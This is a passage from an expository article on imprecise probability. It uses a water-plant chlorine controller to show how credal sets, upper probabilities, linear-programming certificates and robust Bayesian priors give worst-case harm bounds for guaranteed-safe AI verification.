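# Upper probabilities over sets of probability models as worst-case bounds on harm

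## Sets of probabilities and what the verifier reports

An upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in a set assigns to an event. People use such sets when they do not trust a single distribution enough to rely on it alone, perhaps because they have little data or because part of the outcome depends on choices to which nobody can assign probabilities. The study of these sets is called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists statistics, behavioural economics, engineering and computer science among the fields that use it.

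Some AI safety researchers want an AI system to come with a computed bound on the probability that it will cause harm. The bound depends on a model of the world. If that model is a single probability distribution and the distribution is wrong, the bound may be wrong too. A bound that holds for every distribution in a set is more robust, because it holds as long as the true distribution is in the set.

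### A controller in a water plant

Suppose a water plant wants to hand chlorine dosing to an automated controller. Let H be the harmful event that water with too much or too little chlorine reaches customers during a run. The engineers cannot agree on one probability for H, but they agree that it lies between 0.0002 and 0.004 per run. The plant will tolerate a probability of at most 0.001.

Suppose the range comes from the chlorine sensor. It may read true, or low (so that the controller adds too much), or high (so that it adds too little), and nobody has the records to say how often each happens. The engineers can still work out the risk in each case:

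| State of the sensor | Probability of overdose | Probability of underdose | Probability of harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads true | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Reads low | 0.0038 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 |
| Reads high | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |

### World model, safety specification, verifier

The terms used here for checking such a controller come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that defines a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee that others can audit. For the plant, the world model would cover the water, the pumps and the sensor, and the specification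 would require H to be improbable.

In an appendix the authors make this formal. A policy π, which is the controller's way of acting, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over the next action. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

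Here S, A and O are the states, actions and observations, Δ stands for "all probability distributions over", and 𝒫 for "all sets of". A world model that returns a single distribution each time is a special case. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and may report a range instead of a single value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set".

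That definition doesn't specify how to get a single number from the many distributions the world model can return, or which numbers are permissible. The authors ask that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, but they name no figure. We can get a single number by using an upper probability, defining ψ(π, m) as the highest probability of H that the policy incurs under any distribution the world model allows. We can then set a permission threshold τ and count an answer as permissible if ψ(π, m) does not exceed it. Both are choices, and one could just as well put weights on the distributions and take an average.

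Dalrymple and colleagues use human behaviour to illustrate why a world model might return a set. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They instead propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps random, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one. At the plant, the set for the night operator would include both responding to an alarm and not responding.

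### Credal sets and their upper and lower probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi called a set of distributions like this a *credal set*. Most writers take it to be closed and convex. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so if "reads true" and "reads low" are both in the set, their mixture with weights of 30 and 70 per cent is too. A closed set includes its boundary, so in a finite problem like this one, some member attains the highest probability. Convexity is a convention, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out, and the definition does not require it.

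For a credal set 𝓜, the upper and lower probabilities of harm are

$$\overline{P}(H)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}} p(H), \qquad \underline{P}(H)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}} p(H).$$

For the controller they come to 0.004 and 0.0002. We can find them without searching through the infinitely many mixtures. A mixture gives H a weighted average of the probabilities that its ingredients give, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. The maximum is therefore always reached at an *extreme point*, a member that is not a mixture of other members. This credal set is a triangle with the three rows of the table at its corners, so we only need to compare the probabilities that those rows give H. The same argument shows that making a set convex by adding all its mixtures never changes its upper probability.

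Harm also comes in degrees, and for that there is the *upper expectation*, the highest expected value of a quantity over the set:

$$\overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}} E_p[f].$$

Peter Walley, who wrote one of the standard works on the subject, called the upper expectation an upper prevision. An upper probability is the upper expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an overdose makes 100 people ill and an underdose, which lets bacteria through, makes 1,000 ill. The expected number of people ill per run is then 0.11 if the sensor reads true, 0.58 if it reads low and 3.32 if it reads high. The upper expectation is therefore 3.32, from the model in which the sensor reads high, whereas the upper probability of H came from the model in which it reads low. The worst model depends on the question, which is a good reason for the engineers to keep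 the whole set instead of picking one model to use for every question.

The *width* of a credal set is how much it leaves open, and the gap between the upper and lower probability usually indicates it. For the controller, the gap is 0.0038. If the set contains a single distribution, the gap is zero and the upper probability is just a probability. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution. This is total ignorance, in which, as *Regularized e-processes* (2024) puts it, one can say only that the probability of any event that is neither impossible nor certain lies between 0 and 1. An upper probability of 1 is a *vacuous bound*, which is true but gives the plant no information. A single distribution can make the bound vacuous, because the upper probability depends only on the worst member of the set. If the engineers add one under which the sensor is dead and harm is certain, the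 bound jumps from 0.004 to 1, however many sensible models the set also contains.

### Two rules of arithmetic

Upper and lower probabilities are two views of the same set. Under any one distribution, the probability of H is 1 minus the probability of not-H. The distribution that makes H most probable is therefore the one that makes not-H least probable, and

$$\overline{P}(H)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not-}H).$$

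A verifier that reports an upper probability of 0.004 for harm also implicitly reports that a run without harm has a probability of at least 0.996. Using only upper probabilities loses no information, because the lower probability of any event is one minus the upper probability of its complement.

The other rule departs from ordinary probability. If two events cannot both happen, their ordinary probabilities add up to the probability that one or the other happens, but upper probabilities need not add up in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The upper probability of drawing blue is 2/3, since all 60 might be blue, and the upper probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 for the same reason. These add up to 4/3, but the probability of drawing blue or yellow is exactly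 2/3. The 60 marbles cannot be all blue and all yellow at once, so no single distribution gives both colors a probability of 2/3.

The same is true of the controller. The upper probabilities of overdose and underdose are 0.0038 and 0.0033, which add up to 0.0071, but the upper probability of harm is only 0.004 because a sensor cannot read low and high at once. The upper probability of the union never exceeds the sum, since under each distribution the two probabilities add in the ordinary way and neither can exceed its own maximum. The sum is therefore a safe bound, but it can be too strict. With a tolerable level of 0.005, a verifier that bounded each kind of harm separately and added the results would reject a controller that a verifier bounding the probability of H directly would pass. The first verifier would reject it because recording only an interval for each event loses the information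 about which values can occur together.

### A deployment test in the same terms

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, has built a programme around guarantees of this sort. In its founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the usual grounds for releasing an AI model and then the one he would prefer. Evaluators commonly put a finite list of questions to the model and release it if the average rate of unsafe answers is at most p per cent. Or skilled users try to provoke an unsafe answer, and the model goes out if they fail. Dalrymple would rather have a guarantee over an infinite family I of plausible initial conditions C of the environment into which the system goes:

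$$\text{for every } C \in I,\quad P_C(\text{unsafe}) \le p.$$

The phrase "upper probability" does not occur in this test, but the test is one on an upper probability. Each condition C, together with the AI system, fixes a distribution over the courses that events may take, and hence a probability of harm. If every one of these probabilities is at most p, then so is their least upper bound. Conversely, if their least upper bound is at most p, none of them can exceed it. The test is therefore the same as

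$$\sup_{C \in I} P_C(H) \le p,$$

and the left-hand side is the upper probability of H over the set of distributions that I generates. (The formula has a supremum in place of a maximum because an infinite family can approach a value without reaching it.) ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, puts the requirement in terms of models: the probability of harmful outcomes must stay within society's risk criterion for all models in a class. The agency credits the idea of using such classes to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, and describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for the mathematics.

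With p at 0.001, the dosing controller fails because the probability of harm is 0.004 under one admissible condition, a sensor that reads low. If the engineers assumed that the sensor reads correctly 90 per cent of the time, low 5 per cent of the time and high 5 per cent of the time, the average probability of harm would be about 0.00056, and the controller would pass a test based on that average. Relying on that result is justified only if there are good grounds for those percentages.

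That question underlies the terms *Bayesian* and *Knightian*, which recur throughout this literature. Uncertainty is Bayesian when one can assign probabilities to the possibilities and revise them as evidence arrives. It is Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when one can list the possibilities but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple (2024), in a revised text of *Safeguarded AI*, wants both because some of the spaces of possibilities that a safety case must cover come with no probability measure, or even a natural way to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. A credal set can represent both, with Bayesian uncertainty within each distribution and Knightian uncertainty over the choice between distributions.

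Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director of ARIA's programme, rewrote its thesis in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected, and £18 million meant for training specialised models went to mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple had argued in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models would soon have most of the needed abilities. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and water and wastewater operations are listed as a possible application. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still calls for a framework that holds both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and names the step from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as one of the research frontiers to advance.

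*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case bounds to software agents that must obey a security policy enforced by fallible checks, such as a detector of personal data that misses some of it. The verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the checks are correlated. The paper draws on distributionally robust optimization, where a credal set is called an *ambiguity set*.

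### What is in dispute

People agree on the definitions but disagree about the verifier's report, starting with what its figure of 0.004 for the dosing controller means. Some read it as a statement about which bets a person would accept, and others as an upper limit on a true but unknown frequency. The two readings call for different evidence, but neither treats the figure as a best guess at the rate of harm.

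The engineers' probabilities range from 0.0002 to 0.004, a factor of twenty. Including a model in which the sensor reads low is alone enough to raise the upper probability from 0.0035 to 0.004. The decision to include it could rest on data, a disagreement between experts or caution.

The tolerable level of 0.001 lies inside the range, so the run would be allowed under some models in the set and forbidden under others. One rule for such cases is to refuse whenever the upper probability exceeds the tolerable level. Other decision rules, applied to the same set, can let the controller run.

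## Upper probability as a selling price, and how to compute it

On the betting reading, engineers who publish an upper probability of 0.004 for a harm event H will sell, at any price above 0.004, a ticket that pays its holder 1 if H occurs and nothing if it does not. Prices and payouts are in units whose value to the seller does not depend on how many the seller already has. Money comes close to this for small sums.

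The seller of a ticket is in a similar position to the operator of a risky system. The seller receives a small price and owes a large payout if the event happens. Similarly, a plant that switches on the dosing controller saves a little on each run but suffers a large loss if harm occurs.

### From one fair price to two

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who founded probability on betting, required an agent to name a single price P(H), then buy the ticket at any lower price and sell it at any higher one. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes how later writers relaxed this requirement. In 1961 Cedric Smith proposed two prices, a lower one below which the agent buys and an upper one above which the agent sells. The agent may decline to trade at prices between them. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices are equal. In 1975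 Peter Williams extended the scheme to bets that stand only if some condition holds, in a report not published until 2007. Walley's 1991 book developed the theory most people now use.

With a single probability, if one side of a bet has expected value *e*, the other side has expected value −*e*, so at least one side is always acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves no room for suspending judgment, because a person who knows nothing about a coin must still be ready to bet on it one way or the other at any odds. With separate buying and selling prices, that person can decline both sides.

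Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates the gap between buying and selling prices with a game show. A contestant will draw a ball from an urn and win €10,000 if it is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. If he knows only that the urn has no black balls, he can safely pay up to €5,000 for the draw, and he can safely sell his unknown prize for €10,000 or more. A cautious contestant pays no more than €5,000 because all the balls might be red, and accepts no less than €10,000 because they might all be green.

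### What the figure commits its publishers to

The engineers must sell at any price above 0.004. At exactly 0.004 they may sell or not, since the upper probability is only the limit of the prices they accept. They don't have to buy at 0.004, because their buying price is the lower probability, which is 0.0002 for the dosing controller. At a price of 0.002, neither probability determines whether they should buy, sell or decline.

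De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1962 that such a gap costs money. In their example, 100 tickets, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, each pay 100 if an event A occurs. Another 100, at the same prices, each pay 100 if A does not occur. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.63 buys the cheapest 63 tickets of the first kind and the cheapest 37 of the second. They claimed that someone with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only 53 and 27. This second buyer ends up 90 worse off than the first, whether or not A occurs.

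Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this second buyer is following a bad decision rule. When the price of a single ticket falls inside the gap, the buyer has no reason to prefer buying it to doing nothing. But with 200 tickets on offer, the buyer is choosing between combinations of tickets, and nobody should pick a combination that another one beats in every outcome. The person with two prices may therefore buy the same 100 tickets as the person with one. The reply succeeds, but it requires a decision rule in addition to the prices. The philosopher Adam Elga later raised a related objection using bets offered one after another.

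The selling price records what the engineers would accept given what they know. It is not a forecast that harm will occur in at most 4 runs out of 1,000. A series of accidents could show that the price was unwise without showing that the engineers had misreported it. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, meaning that someone's prices are consistent with each other, from external rationality, meaning that they fit the evidence. The tests below check only internal rationality, so engineers who offer the harm ticket for a billionth may still pass them.

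The engineers may also be willing to sell for less than the published price without having said so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought that most such models capture only part of a person's willingness to bet.

### Prices that contradict or undercut each other

To see how prices constrain one another, we need more than one. Take a different hazard at the plant, where an incident is either minor or severe. The engineers make two judgments:

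- The probability of an incident is at most 0.01.
- A minor incident is at least three times as likely as a severe one.

The first judgment commits them to selling a ticket on an incident at 0.01 (strictly, at any price above 0.01, but the difference is too small to matter here). The second commits them to a bet in which they win 1 if there is a minor incident and lose 3 if there is a severe one, because its expected value is at least zero under every distribution that fits the judgment.

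Now let a colleague add an offer to buy tickets on a severe incident at 0.004 each. An outsider can then put together three trades that the plant has agreed to, with these results for the plant:

| Trade | No incident | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one incident ticket at 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.990 | −0.990 |
| Take the minor-against-severe bet once | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Buy four severe tickets at 0.004 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 3.984 |
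| Total | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The plant loses 0.006 whatever happens. A set of prices *avoids sure loss* if no combination of the accepted trades, in any non-negative amounts, loses in every outcome. This is equivalent to the credal set being non-empty, meaning that at least one probability distribution satisfies all the judgments. No distribution does so here, because if a severe incident has a probability of at least 0.004, a minor one must have a probability of at least 0.012. The probability of an incident is then at least 0.016, but the engineers gave 0.01.

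*Coherence* is a stricter condition. It requires that nobody can lower a stated selling price or raise a stated buying price by using the other stated prices. If the colleague instead offers to *sell* severe tickets at 0.004, the contradiction disappears, but the price is still incoherent because the first two judgments already commit the plant to selling at 0.0025.

For a safety bound, a sure loss is a far worse fault than incoherence alone. The incoherent price of 0.004 is still a true upper bound on what the credal set allows, but it is loose, and the plant might lose permission to operate if the tolerable level were 0.003. Judgments that incur a sure loss contradict each other, so there is no credal set and no bound to report.

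### The lowest price that follows from the judgments

The figure of 0.0025 comes from *natural extension*, which finds the tightest bounds that a list of judgments implies without adding any others. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that with finitely many outcomes and judgments this amounts to solving a linear program, in which one maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of no incident, a minor one and a severe one. The program is

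$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & p_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1+p_2\le 0.01,\\
& p_1-3p_2\ge 0,\\
& p_0+p_1+p_2=1,\quad p_0,p_1,p_2\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Since p₁ is at least 3p₂, the probability of an incident is at least 4p₂. That probability is also at most 0.01, so p₂ is at most 0.0025. The distribution with p₀ = 0.99, p₁ = 0.0075 and p₂ = 0.0025 satisfies every constraint, so the upper probability of severe harm is exactly 0.0025. The lower probability is 0, because both judgments allow the probability of an incident to be 0. The engineers are therefore not committed to buying a severe ticket at any positive price.

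Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which approaches the same number from the other side. The dual here works with tickets instead of distributions. It asks for the cheapest basket of tickets, all at prices the engineers already accept as sellers, that pays out at least as much as the harm ticket in every outcome. Let g be the harm ticket, and let f₁ to fₙ be the tickets with stated selling prices. Then

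$$\overline{E}(g)=\min_{\alpha,\;\lambda_i\ge 0}\Big\{\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\overline{P}(f_i)\;:\;\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i f_i(\omega)\ge g(\omega)\ \text{for every outcome } \omega\Big\}.$$

The weight λᵢ is the amount of ticket i in the basket, and α is a fixed sum added to both the basket's price and its payoff in every outcome. This formula is the selling-price counterpart of the one Troffaes gives for buying prices.

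At the plant, f₁ is the incident ticket, with a price of 0.01. The second judgment supplies f₂, a ticket with a price of zero that pays its holder 3 if there is a severe incident and costs the holder 1 if there is a minor one. (Selling it is the minor-against-severe bet.) The dual program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \alpha+0.01\,\lambda_1\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \alpha\ge 0 && \text{(no incident)},\\
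& \alpha+\lambda_1-\lambda_2\ge 0 && \text{(minor)},\\
& \alpha+\lambda_1+3\lambda_2\ge 1 && \text{(severe)},\quad \lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is α = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/4. A quarter of each ticket pays out as follows:

| Ticket | Price | No incident | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of the incident ticket | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 of the second ticket | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
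| Whole basket | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The basket pays exactly what a ticket on a severe incident pays. The engineers have already agreed to make these payouts for 0.0025, so they cannot consistently refuse to sell that ticket for the same price. The two programs give the same value, as they always do when the judgments avoid sure loss.

De Finetti had proved an earlier version of this result for exact prices. If someone has fixed the probabilities of some events, consistency confines the probability of any other event to an interval. Vicig and Seidenfeld quote his comment that the interval means only that the fixed probabilities don't settle the new one, not that the new one is indeterminate. His followers in imprecise probability compute the same interval but treat its endpoints as prices themselves.

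### Why the weights serve as a certificate

An auditor can confirm the bound without knowing how anyone found the weights. It takes one comparison per outcome to see that the basket covers the harm ticket, and one sum to price it. In terms of probabilities, every distribution p that satisfies the two judgments also satisfies

$$p(\text{severe})\;\le\;\tfrac14\,p(\text{incident})+\tfrac14\big[3p(\text{severe})-p(\text{minor})\big]\;\le\;\tfrac14(0.01)+0\;=\;0.0025.$$

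The first inequality holds because the basket pays at least as much as the harm ticket in every outcome. The second applies the engineers' two judgments. The auditor can check both steps without trusting the software or the person who ran it.

Weights that are not optimal still give a valid bound if they satisfy the constraints. For example, a basket with 0.3 of each ticket costs 0.003 and pays 1.2 if there is a severe incident and nothing otherwise, so 0.003 is an upper bound, though higher than necessary. If a solver for the dual stops early with weights that satisfy the constraints, it may therefore overstate the upper probability of harm but cannot understate it. A search through distributions that stops early may understate it, because it may not have reached the worst distribution.

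The certificate depends on the judgments avoiding sure loss. If the colleague who buys severe tickets at 0.004 returns, the plant accepts a combination of trades that loses 0.006 in every outcome, and anyone can add copies of it to the basket. One copy lowers the derived price of the severe ticket from 0.0025 to −0.0035, and further copies lower it without limit. A careless verifier could therefore use contradictory judgments to "prove" that harm is as improbable as anyone likes.

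The remedy is to publish, along with the weights, one distribution that satisfies all the judgments. The distribution found above, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0075 and 0.0025, works. It also shows that nobody can lower the bound without adding a judgment. Neither the weights nor the distribution is evidence that incidents have a probability of at most 0.01.

### Conditional probabilities

The engineers could also have expressed their second judgment by saying that, if an incident happens, the probability that it is severe is at most 1/4. In betting terms, this is a *called-off* price. They sell a ticket on a severe incident for 0.25 and refund the money if there is no incident. They gain nothing if there is no incident, 0.25 if there is a minor one and −0.75 if there is a severe one. These payoffs are a quarter of those in the bet they had already accepted. A conditional judgment of this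 kind adds one linear constraint to the program, here p₂ ≤ 0.25(p₁ + p₂).

Asking for a conditional probability takes more work than stating one. The upper probability of H given an event B is the largest value of the ratio p(H and B)/p(B), and a ratio is not linear. Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* asks instead for the called-off price μ at which the seller's worst expected result is exactly zero:

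$$\overline{E}\big[I_B\,(I_H-\mu)\big]=0,$$

where I_B equals 1 if B occurs and 0 otherwise, and likewise for I_H. For any trial value of μ the left-hand side is an ordinary linear program, so a computer can close in on the right value by repeated halving.

Miranda applies the rule to a race between three horses. The stated prices put horse *a*'s probability of winning between 0.1 and 0.3 and horse *b*'s between 0.25 and 0.4. After learning that horse *c* will not win, *a*'s probability is between 0.2 and about 0.55. Dividing the upper probability of *a*, 0.3, by the lower probability that *a* or *b* wins, 0.4, gives an incorrect upper bound of 0.75, because no single distribution in the set has both values.

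The rule also requires B to have a lower probability above zero, which it does not have in the incident example because incidents may never happen. Miranda explains that coherence then does not determine the conditional price, and the most cautious price consistent with the others is vacuous. If the engineers want their figure of 1/4 to still hold after they learn that an incident has occurred, they should state it as a called-off price from the start. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) proves that natural extension, in a form that follows Williams, does not change coherent called-off prices.

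### How the program grows

Three outcomes are easy to list, but a real safety case may mention dozens of events. Each outcome specifies whether each event happens, so *n* events can produce 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten events give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. The program over distributions has one unknown per outcome and roughly one constraint per judgment, while its dual has one weight per judgment and one constraint per outcome. A certificate for thirty judgments therefore needs only about thirty weights, but an auditor may have to compare payouts in a billion outcomes to check it, unless the problem has structure that makes this unnecessary.

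Better software helps only a little. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) compared three standard algorithms on randomly generated sets of bets. The algorithms could stop as soon as they found a negative value, because any combination of bets that loses in every outcome can be multiplied to make the loss as large as one likes. On small problems they performed about equally well. On large ones, the paper's improved version of the primal-dual method was at least three times as fast as the others. But each new event can double the number of outcomes, so a threefold gain makes room for only one or two more events. For larger problems, people use relaxations, which are easier programs whose answers can only err on the high side.

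### Bets that nobody could collect

The betting interpretation is weakest for catastrophes, the harms AI safety researchers most want to bound. After a catastrophe, the seller may be unable to pay and the buyer may not be there to collect. A seller who expects money to be worthless by then loses nothing by promising it, and so would sell the ticket for almost nothing, however probable the catastrophe.

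Prices also depend on the size of the stake. Suppose a seller is certain that an event has a probability of 0.0025, and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. The seller will want about 0.0025 per unit of payout for a ticket that puts 1 per cent of that wealth at risk, but about 0.0063 for one that puts 90 per cent at risk. The price more than doubles even though the seller's opinion about the event is the same. Miranda notes that money behaves as the theory requires only when the stakes are small compared with a person's capital, and *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) studies buying and selling prices without that assumption.

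Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that one can cap all gains and losses at any amount, however small, without changing which prices are coherent. This is a good answer to the problem of stakes, because the engineers can consider bets worth only pennies. But the cap doesn't help if money becomes worthless. Troffaes assumes that payouts are on a scale that holds its value whatever happens, and no actual currency is sure to do that through a catastrophe.

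De Finetti and Savage conceded that nobody would accept every bet their theory demands. They meant the betting scheme to define probability for an idealised agent who has thought the matter through. On this reading, the engineers' price is what they would charge if someone could guarantee the payout. That makes the definition usable, but also means that no one can test the price by offering to trade.

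### The price as a reserve

*Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) lists coherent risk measures among the special cases of Walley's theory. These are rules from finance for how much capital someone must set aside to make a risky position acceptable. On this reading, the upper expectation of a loss is a reserve, or the lowest premium at which an insurer would not expect to lose money under any distribution in the credal set.

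Say a minor incident costs £1 million and a severe one £200 million. The worst distribution for expected cost is again the one with probabilities of 0.0075 and 0.0025, and it gives

$$0.0075\times £1\text{m}+0.0025\times £200\text{m}=£507{,}500.$$

A regulator could charge the plant this amount before each run. The charge could influence what the plant does without anyone having to find a buyer for a ticket or collect anything afterwards.

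However, a reserve of £507,500 would not pay for a £200 million accident. Insurers can cover such an accident at a water plant by pooling many separate risks, so that premiums from the plants that have no accident pay for the one that does. Pooling cannot cover a disaster that strikes every policyholder at once or destroys the insurer. In that case, the premium only makes a risky action more expensive.

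### Levi's reading without bets

Isaac Levi gave credal sets a meaning that does not involve tickets. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) distinguishes two things a set of distributions can represent. The set may list guesses at one probability that the agent holds, or ought to hold, but cannot pin down. Levi calls such a probability *imprecise*, and someone who believes in single probabilities can easily accept it. Or the set may contain all the distributions that the agent regards as permissible for calculating expected values, with none of them uniquely correct. Levi calls this *indeterminate* probability. After careful thought, an agent may refuse to settle on one number because, on the evidence, any particular number would be what Levi calls "unwarranted and arbitrary".

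Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, shows that the distinction affects behavior. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were acting on one hidden probability distribution, the first choice would mean that blue had a probability below 1/3 and the second that yellow did, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. On the first interpretation of the set, making both choices is therefore a mistake. Levi holds that it can be rational, because each choice is best under some permissible distribution and the agent need not use the same one for both.

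For the engineers, an upper probability of 0.0025 would then mean that they have ruled out every distribution that gives a severe incident a higher probability, but not ruled out at least one that gives it exactly that probability. The linear program stays the same, but the judgments are now conditions that a permissible distribution must meet. Judgments that would have implied a sure loss now leave no permissible distribution. This interpretation does not depend on whether money would still have value after the harm.

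In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) argues that what a credal set means depends on how the agent uses it to choose. Two plants could therefore publish the same 0.0025 and mean different things by it if they followed different decision rules. Levi criticises Walley for adopting maximality, a more permissive rule than the one Levi defends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* observes that Levi also says little about how evidence determines the set, beyond requiring every permissible distribution to give probability 1 to whatever the agent takes as known. The engineers could not use that requirement to decide whether to put the limit on incidents at 0.01 or at 0.05. If they chose 0.05, the upper probability of severe harm would rise in proportion, to 0.0125.

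## Sets of prior beliefs updated by data

Test runs are one source of evidence for choosing between such figures. Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over something unknown, and uses data to turn it into a *posterior*. Let the unknown be the harm rate θ, the probability that any one run of the dosing controller ends in harm, and assume for now that θ never changes and that runs are independent. The posterior weight of each possible rate is proportional to its prior weight times its *likelihood*, the probability that this rate gives to the observed data. For k harms in n runs the likelihood is

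$$L(\theta)=\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

A safety record usually contains few harms or none, so the choice of prior can determine the estimated probability of harm. One response is to update every prior in a set and report the highest resulting posterior probability. The approaches below all do this, but they use different sets of priors.

### One prior with an allowance for error

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. It suits someone who can state a prior π₀ but suspects that it is partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, represent that suspicion by taking all priors of the form

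$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,q.$$

Here q is a *contamination*, which in the widest version can be any distribution, and ε reflects how much error in π₀ seems possible.

Let A be a claim about the rate, such as "θ is at least 0.001", and let m be the average likelihood under π₀. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of A under a contaminated prior is

$$P(A\mid\text{data})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,\pi_0(A\mid\text{data})+\varepsilon\int_A L\,dq}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon\int L\,dq}.$$

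To make this as large as possible, q should put no weight outside A, because weight there increases only the denominator. Weight inside A adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which raises any fraction below 1, so the more likelihood q collects there the better. An average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst q therefore sits entirely on the rate in A that fits the data best. Writing L_A for the likelihood there, we get

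$$\overline{P}(A\mid\text{data})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,\pi_0(A\mid\text{data})+\varepsilon L_A}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon L_A}.$$

The lower probability comes from putting q on the best-fitting rate *outside* A. Al-Labadi and Evans prove both formulas in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) and credit them to the statistician Peter Huber, who published them in 1973.

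Suppose the engineers' π₀ puts 0.99 on a harm rate of 0.0001 and 0.01 on a rate of 0.01, and that 1,000 runs then pass without harm. The likelihoods are about 0.905 for the low rate and 0.000043 for the high one. Under π₀ alone, the posterior probability of the high rate is about 4.8×10⁻⁷. With ε = 0.1, it can be as high as

$$\frac{0.9\times 4.3\times10^{-7}+0.1\times 4.3\times10^{-5}}{0.9\times 0.896+0.1\times 4.3\times10^{-5}}\approx 5.8\times10^{-6}.$$

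That is twelve times higher but still looks reassuringly small, mainly because the engineers asked about a rate that the data had already discredited. If they ask instead whether the rate is at least 0.001, q can move to 0.001, where 1,000 clean runs have a likelihood of 0.37. The upper posterior probability is then about 0.044, although π₀ still gives 4.8×10⁻⁷. The upper probability is higher because 1,000 runs are too few to rule out a rate of 0.001, which the engineers never considered.

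A contamination q concentrated on the single most damaging rate may seem too extreme. Berger and Berliner therefore also study smaller classes, in which q must be symmetric with a single peak, or the whole prior must have a single peak. Moreno, Martinez and Cano describe classes in which q must assign the same probabilities as π₀ to chosen ranges. If the engineers are confident that a rate of at least 0.001 has a prior probability of 0.01, and require q to match this, the upper posterior falls from 0.044 to about 0.00044. This hundredfold reduction is only as reliable as the engineers' judgment of that one prior probability.

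Data that contradict π₀ widen the range. Al-Labadi and Evans show that inferences can lose their robustness when the true value lies in the tails of the prior, which they call prior-data conflict. Suppose the 1,000 runs had produced five harms. Neither of the engineers' two rates fits that result well, but 0.01 fits it far better than 0.0001, so updating π₀ gives a probability of 0.9998 to a rate of at least 0.01. A contamination at 0.005 fits the data better still. With ε = 0.1, the probability of a rate of at least 0.01 ranges from 0.02 to almost 1, which shows that the 0.9998 came from the engineers' short list of rates.

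### Other neighbourhoods of a prior

There are other ways to say that a prior is roughly right. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) lists several. A *total variation* class contains every distribution that differs from π₀ by at most ε in the probability of any event. A *density ratio* class limits how far the odds between any two events can move, for example by no more than a factor of 2. For the 1,000 clean runs, the classes give these upper posterior probabilities:

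| Class around π₀ | Rate is 0.01, with only two rates possible | Rate is at least 0.001, with any rate possible |
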